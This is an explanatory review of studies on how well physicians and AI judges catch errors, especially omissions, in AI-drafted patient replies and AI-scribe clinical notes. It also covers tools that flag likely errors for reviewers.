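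The checker was not very reliable, as its labels exactly matched a physician's for only half of a sample of 100 drafts. The physician found at least one error in 57 of the 100, but the researchers had balanced flagged and unflagged drafts in the sample, so the rate across all drafts was probably lower. The checker flagged only 36 errors in the drafts that clinicians used, too few to show which kinds clinicians tend to let through, and clinicians may have corrected some before sending.

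Clinicians would presumably discard fewer drafts if newer models wrote them. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing where the replies came from. Drafts from Epic, a widely used record system, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while those from systems using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need less editing. Patients might receive fewer bad replies overall, but when a draft did miss an emergency, a physician would be less likely to have discarded it and written their own reply.

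## Physicians signing clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe

A physician checking a note from an AI scribe usually has less to compare it with than one checking a reply to a patient's message. The message is on the screen, but the note's source is a conversation that has already ended.

O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, describe how a scribe produces a note. A microphone records the visit, and speech recognition software transcribes the recording, marking who said what. A language model picks out what seems clinically relevant and drafts the note, sometimes also using the patient's existing record. The physician edits and approves the draft, which then enters the record. Some products keep the recording and transcript, while others delete them. O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate.

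Transcription and drafting can both introduce errors. In a test on narrated orthodontic records, one speech recognition system turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into a minimum of ten minutes. The language model can then leave out something in the transcript or add something that isn't there.

Even a physician who still has the transcript is unlikely to read much of it. A 15-minute conversation runs to roughly 2,000 words, and reading that much for every patient would use up much of the time the scribe saves. So physicians mostly check the draft against memory. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) argues that this makes omissions harder to catch than additions. The physician only has to recognise that a listed drug is one the patient doesn't take, but has to recall an omitted penicillin allergy unprompted, perhaps after seeing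 several more patients.

The argument is plausible, but it needs testing on scribe notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points out that physicians in the experiment with AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as inaccuracies. However, those physicians had the patient's message available to them. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, find that the published evidence doesn't show whether clinicians are competent to review scribe notes or whether they actually review them.

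Regulators still rely on the physician's review. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a visit for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues note that this classification depends on the clinician's review. *Regulating the drafting fiction* finds that official guidance treats verification as the central safeguard but does not define it consistently. One document requires the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", but a physician working from memory can confirm only that the note contains everything they remember.

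Sometimes the physician's memory contains the same error as the note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes processed simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors, 10 of them in translating the patient's words. One scribe carried 8 of those 10 into its notes and the other carried all 10. In one case, the interpreter left out the patient's remark about not hearing well, so a physician who doesn't speak the patient's language wouldn't know the patient had said it.

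### What 31 physicians found in their own notes

The best evidence from real visits comes from a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of the drafts for errors. They rated the risk each error would pose if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent harm).

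| Kind of error | Definition | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | Something the physician would have included is missing | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | The draft contains something nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | Something from the visit is in the draft by mistake, or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |

Omissions form the largest group partly because the survey divides errors of commission into two groups. Hallucinations were less common but more often serious. In one draft, the scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned. In another, it wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. The serious omissions included a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

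Of the 356 graded drafts, 114 (32%) had at least one problem, and 19 (5.3%) had one that the physician rated 4 or 5. If the same share applied to all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained a potentially serious error before review. But the graded drafts were not a random sample. Taylor's team asked each physician to grade 20, and most graded fewer.

These figures are probably too low, especially for omissions, because the physicians graded their own notes. They graded half of the notes at least 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. A physician who had forgotten the weight loss would have reported no omission. For example, if 30% of drafts left out something the physician would have wanted, and physicians remembered it in 60% of those cases, the survey would have produced the 18% that Taylor reports.

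The published counts also seem to treat errors rated 0 as no error. One physician gave that rating to advice on substance abuse that the scribe had invented. Some bias may instead inflate the counts, since physicians judged omissions against what they would have written, which is partly a matter of taste.

The more important problem for judging review is that the survey counts only the errors physicians noticed, and they presumably corrected most of these before signing. The errors that reached the record are more likely to be ones missing from the survey. Physicians may also have read more carefully than usual because the form asked about four specific kinds of error.

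In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom used a scribe. About a third of these users said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. Like Taylor's survey, this one could capture only errors that respondents had noticed, but it suggests where unnoticed errors might be. Users most often reported extra errors in visits with several people in the room (38%) and with patients who had complex histories (35%), which are probably also the visits physicians find hardest to remember accurately.

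### What the share of edited words shows

The vendor in the Davis pilot also measured how much physicians changed the drafts. Across the 960 notes with usable figures, physicians edited a median of 9.0% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words edited.

The amount a physician edits does not reliably show how carefully they review. The physician at 1.9% may have had short, routine visits that the scribe handled well, and the one at 69.3% may have disliked its style. The amount of editing also need not match the number of errors reported. The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no errors in any of the 26 drafts they graded, yet the median edit in their notes was 34.4%, almost four times the overall figure. The edit figures cover only 21 of their notes, which may not be the ones they graded.

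A serious correction can also be short. A physician can fix a false statement that the patient has diabetes by deleting one sentence, while reordering two paragraphs might change a fifth of the note. Taylor suggests monitoring the share of notes that physicians edit heavily and the share they leave unedited, as an early sign that their vigilance is changing. A sudden rise in unedited notes would be worth investigating, although a better scribe would also cause one.

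### Three audits and three error rates

Biro's team counted errors in drafts under more controlled conditions, using scripts they prepared from 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the physician's part aloud to one of two commercial scribes, then looked for errors in the resulting drafts. They found 127 errors in 44 drafts, and 88 of the errors were omissions. Omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's.

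Fox and colleagues counted errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribes drafted from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. The main count used no human reviewers. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two AI models then checked the more important ones against the full transcript, under instructions to reject any where they could reasonably defend the note, and a third settled disagreements. The models upheld at least one error in 177 notes (31.3%).

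| Study | Who looked for errors | Drafts with an error | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | The treating physicians, hours later | 32% of 356 | 45% |
| Biro | Residents who had just read out the script | 70% of 44 | 69% |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models with the transcript | 31% of 565 | 23% |

(Taylor's 45% counts each kind of error at most once per draft.)

The first and third rates are almost the same, but this is weak evidence that either is right. The AI models had access to everything the physicians might have forgotten, which should raise their count, but they also rejected about nine in ten candidates, which lowers it. These effects may cancel out by chance.

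The census rate also depends heavily on choices that Fox and colleagues made. The lenient instruction raised the share of flagged notes from 28% to 97%. Under the same strict instruction, one AI model flagged 27.8% of a sample of notes and another flagged 54.8%. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. The scribes had no access to patient records, and they often invented a name, sex or date that a hospital's system might have supplied. Excluding those errors lowers the overall rate from 31.3% to 24.8%.

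The number of confirmed omissions depends especially on the standard used. The AI models upheld 24.6% of the candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by comparing two numbers, but to confirm an omission they have to decide whether the fact belonged in the note, and where. Fox and colleagues examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the models had rejected 10 because the fact appeared somewhere else in the note. A clinician who looks for an allergy under "Allergies" and finds nothing might well call that an omission.

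Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidate errors the models had upheld. They judged 32 of the 33 upheld candidates to be real errors, but also all 13 of the rejected ones. Either the models were stricter than practising clinicians, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever somebody asks them to check.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need outside evaluation. They say they used none of Composo's products to measure the errors, and they released their instructions and all 618 findings. They withheld the notes because of the scribe companies' terms of service, so outsiders can't fully recheck the counts.

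None of these audits measures what a signing physician would have caught. Fox and colleagues cite the nearest figure, which comes from a preprint by employees of a scribe company. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians noticed errors in about a quarter of the flawed notes, but they did better if many of the points it flagged were trivial.

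Older evidence is more encouraging. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition on its own tends to produce misheard words, which often look odd enough for a reviewer to notice. A language model that fits a misheard word into a sensible sentence makes the error harder to notice.

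### What clinicians change

Edits to real notes show what physicians pay attention to. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 passages and recorded the topic of each, or the topics when there were several.

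| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Tone and expressions of certainty | 7.2% |

Clinicians edited the drafts for clinical content as well as wording. They corrected doses, changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, and removed symptoms that didn't belong to the current illness. In code review, by contrast, most comments concern maintainability. Clinical content may stand out to physicians because they have seen the patient and often need the note for the next visit.

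The audits find errors in many of the same places. The largest group in the census, 111 of the 618 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One patient could take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note listed 500 mg, half the full dose. Another group involved tests recorded as done that the physician had only planned, such as an electrocardiogram (a heart tracing) the patient still had to book.

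This overlap does not mean that clinicians catch most of these errors, because a count of edits, like a count of code review comments, doesn't measure how many errors remain. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or final notes were correct. All 200 notes contained edits, so the study provides no evidence about notes that physicians sign unchanged.

Many edits add information the scribe didn't have rather than correct its mistakes. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), who are affiliated with the scribe company Abridge, studied edits to one part of the note, the physician's assessment and plan, in 30,000 visits. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a physician might add a laboratory result that arrived after the visit, or a finding they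 had not mentioned aloud.

A recording is an incomplete source for a clinical note because some of what belongs in the note is known only to the physician. A physician who examines a rash without describing it aloud has to add the description afterward. An auditor with the full transcript could not tell that the description was missing, and might even class it as an invention once the physician had added it.

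Physicians also change how certain a note sounds. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) finds that clinicians' replacement edits added hedges more often than they removed them. Guo and colleagues give the example of "due to" becoming "likely due to". An added hedge may correct a draft that overstated the physician's certainty about the diagnosis, or the physician may have become less sure since the visit.

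### What physicians leave out when they write by hand

An omission in an AI draft matters less if the physician would have left the same thing out. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a hospital in Seoul. The AI drafted discharge notes from the emergency department's written records, not from a recording. Six physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases themselves and, after an hour's break, edited the AI's drafts for the same cases.

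The researchers found omissions in six drafts. Of the 36 notes that the physicians had written by hand for those six cases, 21 (58%) left out the same item as the draft. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. They may be right, but physicians can also forget things that matter, and the physicians who wrote the other 15 notes thought the item worth including.

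The audit also found one invented passage, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it when they edited the draft, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This result is much better than the one in the experiment with flawed messages, but it concerns a single passage, and the physicians had already written up the case themselves. Song and colleagues don't report how many physicians restored the six omitted items while editing, so it's unclear whether they were better at removing invented content than at restoring omissions.

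Three other physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each one was written.

| Average rating | Written by hand | AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

The edited notes were better than the handwritten ones on all three measures, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and, in the raters' view, slightly less correct. Some physicians may have cut details that the raters valued. The differences were small, and the raters agreed only moderately on completeness and less on correctness. When the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case, the drafts and edited notes differed clearly only in conciseness.

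Scribes that work from conversation don't necessarily do as well. The Hospitalist describes a comparison in which AI scribes' notes scored below human-written ones on every measure. In a case of acute low back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The Seoul system had an easier task in one respect, because it summarised records in which a clinician had already decided what to write. Its developers had also trained it on that hospital's own notes.

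### How a signed error spreads

Other people and systems start to use a note once the physician signs it. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) lists some of the ways an error can then spread. A colleague may copy the text into a later note or summarise it in a referral. Staff may use it for orders and billing codes, and another AI tool may take it as input. Copying is common even without AI. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found 54% to 78% duplication across successive hospital notes.

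In one error from the census, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording, and the scribe wrote that the patient was allergic to aspirin. Suppose the physician signs this note and a colleague repeats the allergy in a referral letter. A cardiologist who checks the letter against the note will find that they agree, because both contain the scribe's error. If the patient later has a heart attack, a doctor may withhold aspirin because of the recorded allergy.

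Copied errors can therefore get past even a careful check. When the next AI tool drafts a summary from the chart, a reviewer who compares every line with the chart will find support for the aspirin allergy. The Seoul system drafts discharge notes this way, from what a clinician wrote earlier in the visit. Its physicians could notice when a draft mentioned a splint that wasn't in the records, but if the first record had wrongly mentioned one, the draft would have matched the record.

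If a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, one of Sorin and Klang's examples, the symptom can't be copied into later notes, and the next clinician may not know that the patient ever mentioned it. A patient can correct an invented allergy when a nurse reads out the list, but a missing symptom gets into the record only if somebody asks about it again or the patient raises it. By then, the recording of the visit may no longer exist.

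Sorin and Klang's article is a commentary, so it doesn't measure how often any of this happens. They want researchers to follow errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note into later documents. The researchers would need to keep the original recordings, because a later copy of a note can't show whether the first note was right.

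## Looking for facts that a clinical note leaves out

A physician can look for inventions in a scribe's note by checking whether each line is true, but this won't reveal omissions, because they have no line to check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) develops this point into a formal argument about when a reviewer can be sure that nothing is missing. The paper focuses mainly on answer keys and software tests written by AI models, but the argument applies to any list and any reviewer, human or machine.

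### What a reviewer can name

Suppose a note lists three medicines, and the reviewer can phone a pharmacist who knows everything the patient takes but will only answer questions like "Does she take this drug?" The reviewer can find any drug that doesn't belong on the list by asking three questions. But to show that the list is complete, the reviewer has to ask about every other drug the patient might be taking. If the reviewer stops early, the patient could be taking a drug they didn't ask about, and the pharmacist's answers would have been the same.

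A reviewer in this position can find a missing drug only by thinking of it first. The pharmacist already makes no mistakes about individual drugs, so better judgement about them wouldn't help.

The argument assumes that the reviewer can ask only about items they can name, can't ask about every candidate, and has no proof of completeness, such as the number of items there should be. If the pharmacist mentions that the patient takes four medicines, the reviewer knows that one is missing, though not which. Chen and colleagues also point out that although the argument shows that a reviewer can't rule out omissions, the reviewer may still notice one. For example, a physician who sees no diabetes drug in the note of a patient with diabetes will probably think of metformin.

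A source document can make it practical to check for every fact the note might have left out. If the pharmacist sends the patient's prescription record and it lists five drugs, the reviewer can check the note for all five in a minute. A transcript similarly narrows the search in a scribe's note, because the scribe can only have dropped facts that somebody said. The reviewer still has to pick those facts out of the conversation and decide which ones belong in the note. The transcript also won't contain anything that nobody said, such as the answer to a question about pregnancy that the physician never asked.

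### Having the source and using it

Even a complete list of candidates doesn't help much if the reviewer doesn't go through it. Chen and colleagues took lists of words, removed two correct entries or added two wrong ones, and asked GPT-5.1 to repair them. In one version of the task, the list was supposed to contain every word with a given meaning, so the model had to produce the missing words itself. In the other, it had 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter".

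Giving GPT-5.1 the candidates raised the share of wrong words it caught from 86% to 94%, and the share of missing words from 57% to 64%, so the gap between the two stayed about the same. The model could have found every missing word by testing the 15 candidates one at a time, but evidently it often didn't.

GPT-5.1 also proposed additions to 84% of the lists that were already correct without the candidates, and to 54% with them. After subtracting these rates, Chen and colleagues cannot distinguish the model's success at finding missing words from a general tendency to add words, even with the candidates. The subtraction seems too harsh, since adding any word to a correct list is much easier than naming the specific missing word.

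In a related task, GPT-5.1 had to write such lists from scratch. Its score rose from 0.67 to 0.98 out of 1 when the researchers let it reason before answering. They think reasoning allowed it to apply the rule to each word in turn.

Models have similar trouble with longer texts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test by Fu and others in which models saw an original document and an edited copy side by side. Their scores for finding inserted passages ranged from 86% to 99.5%, depending on the kind of text, and dropped by an average of 57% for deleted passages. Fu's team attributes the drop to the attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to each other, because a gap contains no words to relate. Marking each gap recovered much of the loss, but a reviewer would need to know where the gaps are to mark them.

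### Five hundred pairs of notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the team that ran the census of commercial scribes, tests the problem on clinical notes. The team examined AI judges, which are models that read the transcript of a visit and the resulting note, then flag problems.

Fox and colleagues first needed notes that they knew were missing a particular fact. Public datasets pair transcripts with notes written by clinicians, but these notes were a poor standard. An AI audit of 98 notes found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note, and an average of 7 or 11 per note, depending on the dataset.

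The team therefore started from the transcripts. One model listed the important facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list. On consultations the team had written, this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts the writers had noted down. Models then corrected each note to agree with its list and made copies with one planted error each. This produced 500 pairs, each with a corrected note and a flawed copy. In 298 pairs, the flawed copy lacks a fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In the other 202, it contains an added or altered fact.

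About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the team's checks. In other pairs, the researchers deliberately left a fragment or a full restatement of the fact elsewhere in the note.

They then tried eight versions of an AI judge, varying whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. The judge always had the transcript and rated the flawed and clean copies separately. A judge that guessed would put a pair in the right order half of the time, counting a tie as half correct.

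The eight versions ordered the pairs correctly 79% to 94% of the time for errors of commission, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. The instructions explain a little of this difference. In four versions, they covered only whether the transcript supported what the note said, and a note can leave out an allergy without saying anything unsupported. But the four versions whose instructions also covered missing information did only slightly better on omissions, at 54% to 63%.

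A clinic has only one copy of each note, so it needs a judge that can flag flawed notes without a clean copy for comparison. The best of the eight judges flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, so its flags are almost useless as a sign that something is missing.

These results describe one GPT-family model that did no reasoning before answering. A Gemini model flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and 2% of clean notes. It still ordered 96% of pairs correctly for commissions, but only 68% for omissions. The researchers could not switch off its reasoning completely, so its improvement over the GPT-family model may come from the reasoning, the model itself or both.

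### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues had better results with a checklist of facts than with asking whether anything was missing. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A model then checks whether each of the roughly 38 remaining facts is in the note, and the system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

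They also tested a single prompt, produced by an automatic search for better instructions, that tells the model to list the facts first and then look for each one. The prompt worked well only when the model could reason at length. The prompt's rule is to flag any note that scores below a perfect ten in at least two of three runs.

| Share of notes flagged | Constructed, fact removed | Constructed, clean | Real, known omission | Real, no known error |
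|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Checklist | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

On the constructed notes, both methods clearly beat the ordinary judge, but the better one still missed almost two thirds of the omissions. Both did better on omissions graded critical, of which the checklist caught 40% and the single prompt caught 59%. The checklist costs about 45 cents per note and identifies the missing fact. The single prompt costs about 5 cents but returns only a score, so somebody has to reread the note to find what is missing.

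As with the 15 words, giving the model a list of facts helped less than making it go through the list. In a further experiment on a subset of the pairs, an ordinary judge put 57% of the omission pairs in the right order. Adding the list to its instructions, while still asking for one overall score, raised the figure to 63%. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised it to 79%.

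Averaging the verdicts also loses much of the benefit. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the facts on their lists, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the average. On the same subset, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of omissions at a false alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging any note with a missing critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

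The checklist is worse at catching invented content. When notes were scored by the share of checklist facts they contained, it ordered only 66% of the commission pairs correctly, fewer than any of the eight ordinary judges. A note that wrongly says the patient has diabetes can still contain every fact on the checklist. A clinic that replaced its ordinary judge with the checklist would probably catch more missing allergies but fewer invented diagnoses, so it would need to run both. The single prompt avoids this problem, as it ordered 98% of the commission pairs correctly.

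Neither method catches many deletions when the note still states the fact elsewhere. Of the 57 notes where a full restatement remained, the checklist flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Whether these count as omissions is debatable, since a physician who reads the whole note can still find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs the team built, the restatement was under a different heading, so a reader who looks only under "Allergies" might miss it.

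### How far to trust the results

The constructed notes may favour the checklist, because the team made it and the answer key in much the same way, by having models extract facts from transcripts. The team responds that a simpler checklist, which used different instructions and a different model to extract the facts, ordered the pairs about equally well. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the checklist and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which judgment came from which. The physician sided with the checklist all ten times, but is one of the paper's authors. No independent clinician has confirmed that a good note should contain the removed facts.

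Fox and colleagues' commercial interest matters here, as it did in the census, because they designed the checklist. They have released the constructed notes, the prompts and the models' verdicts, so others can check most of the work.

The results on real notes are a more serious reason for caution. The researchers ran the methods on 261 notes from the census, of which 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no known error. The single prompt caught 85% of the notes with a known omission but also flagged 44% of the others. Suppose 150 of a clinic's 1,000 notes have an omission of this kind and the rest have no known error. At these rates, the prompt would flag about 128 of the 150 and 376 of the other 850. Three quarters of its flags would then be on notes with no known error, and physicians might soon stop reading the flags.

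Some of those flags could be correct, since the census was strict and may have missed omissions. By the checklist's criteria, real notes lacked an average of 2.0 facts each, compared with 1.1 for the constructed ones. Real notes leave out many things, so the 174 that appeared clean were probably incomplete. The false alarm rates are therefore upper limits, but nobody knows how far above the true rates they are.

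Changing the cut-off helps. When the single prompt flagged only scores below eight, it caught 32% of the notes with a known omission and flagged 5% of those without a known error. The ordinary judge caught 30%, with almost twice the false alarm rate. The researchers chose the new cut-off using the same notes they tested it on, so it may work less well on other notes. A clinic would have to set its own cut-off using notes that somebody had already checked thoroughly.

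### Which facts belong in the note

A list of everything in the source is too long to be a useful checklist. The simpler checklist had about 62 facts per visit and flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because even a good note leaves some out. Fox and colleagues' own checklist had a milder form of this problem. When they also flagged notes that lacked a moderately important fact, detection rose to 59%, but false alarms rose to 36% because many clean notes lacked one too.

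Choosing the facts is even harder when the source is a patient's whole chart. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used clinicians' past summaries to learn what a summary of a hospital stay should contain, so that they could check AI-written ones for omissions. Their data covered 5,000 admissions, with an average of about 580 sentences of notes each.

An AI model labelled every sentence in the charts according to whether the clinician's summary had stated its content, reflected it indirectly or left it out. Lin and colleagues then trained a smaller model to predict from the chart alone which sentences a clinician would use. For a new admission, OmitEHR takes the 100 highest-scoring sentences, and another AI model checks whether the new summary covers each one. OmitEHR reports the uncovered sentences as possible omissions.

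For each of 25 summaries, two clinicians reviewed the ten possible omissions ranked highest by OmitEHR and the ten ranked highest by a system that asked an AI model to rate the importance of every sentence. The clinicians did not know which system had produced each suggestion. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten as clinically meaningful, compared with 3.3 of the other system's ten. OmitEHR was also cheaper, at 3 to 13 cents per summary.

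Learning from what clinicians wrote seems to work better than asking a model what matters, but the clinicians' test was fairly lenient. A suggestion counted as a confirmed omission if just one of its two reviewers approved it, and each came with a short AI-written explanation of its context, which may have made it more persuasive. The clinicians also reviewed only suggested omissions, so their review doesn't show how many OmitEHR missed.

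OmitEHR also isn't suited to finding facts that clinicians routinely leave out, because it detects departures from their normal practice. If their summaries usually omit a patient's hearing loss, the model will learn to give it a low score, and OmitEHR won't report it when an AI summary omits it too. Such shared omissions may be common, since the physicians in Seoul often left out the same items as the AI draft when they wrote discharge notes by hand.

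### Whether people share the weakness

Fox and colleagues suspect that only AI judges show the difference between commissions and omissions. Their main evidence is the experiment by Biro's team, in which physicians missed omissions and inaccuracies in replies to patients about equally often. But the experiment included only 40 judgements of each kind, so the true rates could easily differ by 15 or 20 percentage points.

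*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison. Twelve radiologists in China each reviewed 100 emergency radiology reports, half of which contained planted errors. The 64 errors included 12 omissions and 8 "insertions", which were wrong or substituted words. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, an AI model, with and without six example reports in its instructions.

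| Reviewer | Omissions caught | Insertions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Four senior radiologists | 75% | 88% |
| Four attending radiologists | 67% | 59% |
| Four residents | 44% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without examples | 25% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with examples | 100% | 50% |

(One attending's published counts by type add up to three fewer than that radiologist's total, so the second row may be slightly low.)

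The abstract gives omission detection rates of 25% and 50% for two of the residents. In the detailed counts, the first resident caught five of twelve omissions, or 42%, which agrees with that resident's total. Across all twelve radiologists, the detection rates were 62% for omissions and 63% for insertions.

But many of these omissions were visible in the report itself. A radiology report has one section describing what the images show and another giving the conclusion. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the description includes fluid in the sinuses, but the conclusion is "Normal study". A reader can catch this by comparing the two sections. Another example is "fracture" in place of "no fracture", where the missing word makes the statement false, so it would be a commission under most definitions.

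DeepSeek-R1's results are another reason not to read much into the radiologists' equal scores. Without examples, the model did no worse on omissions than on insertions, and with examples it did better on omissions. Neither the model nor the radiologists had more trouble with omissions, possibly because these reports make omissions easy to see. We can't infer from this comparison whether radiologists would do equally well with an omission that leaves no trace.

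Having the source available may help people less than one would hope. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bedi and others in which clinicians who had the source document found about half of the omissions. That rate is higher than the one in Biro's experiment and lower than the radiologists' rate in Shen's, but the three are not directly comparable. The reviewers checked different documents, the errors differed in how serious and how common they were, and an "omission" could be a missing warning about a blood clot or a missing word. None of the studies gave people and an AI judge the same scribe notes.

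To settle the matter, researchers could give clinicians and AI judges the same notes and transcripts, and plant errors in only a minority of the notes. Each error should come in two matched versions, so that some readers see a note that omits the clindamycin allergy and others see one that records an allergy to a different drug. Otherwise, a difference in detection might only mean that the missing facts were less important than the altered ones. The notes that Fox and colleagues released would be a good start, but researchers would have to create the matched versions. They would also need to record false alarms.

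The experiment would take a long time. If clinicians catch 30% of omissions and 40% of commissions, researchers need about 350 independent judgements of each kind of error to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one note in five is flawed, they would have to read about 3,500 notes with their transcripts. At ten minutes each, this would take nearly 600 hours.

Physicians usually check a scribe's note from memory. A study of this kind of checking would need physicians to see actors playing patients and then review the notes later the same day, some with the transcript and some without. If those with the transcript caught omissions as often as false statements, but those without it caught omissions less often, the difference would come from forgetting the visit rather than from a general tendency to overlook missing facts.

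## Showing reviewers where the errors may be

A fact-by-fact check can also show the reviewer which fact a note is missing. Other software can highlight a doubtful phrase in a translation or list suspected bugs in a code change. A reviewer who can't check everything can then start with the places most likely to be wrong. But they may also stop there and miss errors they would have found by reading the whole draft. To judge whether such help is worthwhile, researchers need to know how many errors reviewers catch, both among those the software marks and among those it doesn't.

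### Four experiments

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) highlighted suspect words in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gave programmers a finished review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or add to. In medicine, *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) flagged sentences in the source that an AI-written summary seemed to have left out. At OpenAI, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gave people reviewing ChatGPT's code a list of objections from CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code.

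| Experiment | Reviewers | Help from software | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarti and colleagues | 24 professional translators | Highlighted words | Translators without highlights |
| Tufano and colleagues | 29 professional developers, 72 reviews | A written review to start from | Reviews written from scratch |
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians, 75 reviews | Flags on apparent omissions | The same clinicians without flags |
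| McAleese and colleagues | Paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience | A written critique to start from | Contractors alone and CriticGPT alone |

Of the 42 professionals in the translation study, 18 prepared highlights or judged the results. The other 24 edited the same texts under four conditions, with three translators per condition in each language. The first group had no highlights. The second saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, which was the best guide the researchers could make. The third saw highlights from a model trained on human error annotations, and the fourth saw highlights where the translation system's uncertainty was highest.

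Tufano and colleagues also tested an ideal assistant. They wrote a review that listed every issue they had planted, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants that a machine had generated it.

### What happens to marked errors

Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as removing a "not", swapping two numbers, and replacing one enzyme's name with another's. Translators without highlights edited 44% of these errors, and those with highlights edited 60% to 63%, depending on the kind of highlight. These figures include some errors that the highlights missed. The trained model marked six of the errors in both languages, and for those six the rate rose from 61% without highlights to 78% with them.

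The clinicians had to highlight important content missing from a summary and then edit the summary. They highlighted 50.4% of the omissions without flags and 60.3% with them, an improvement that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The published averages imply that they highlighted about 67% of the omissions that the software had flagged. The answer key came from GPT-5 and the flags from GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of the same model, so both may miss the same omissions, which would make the flags look better than they are.

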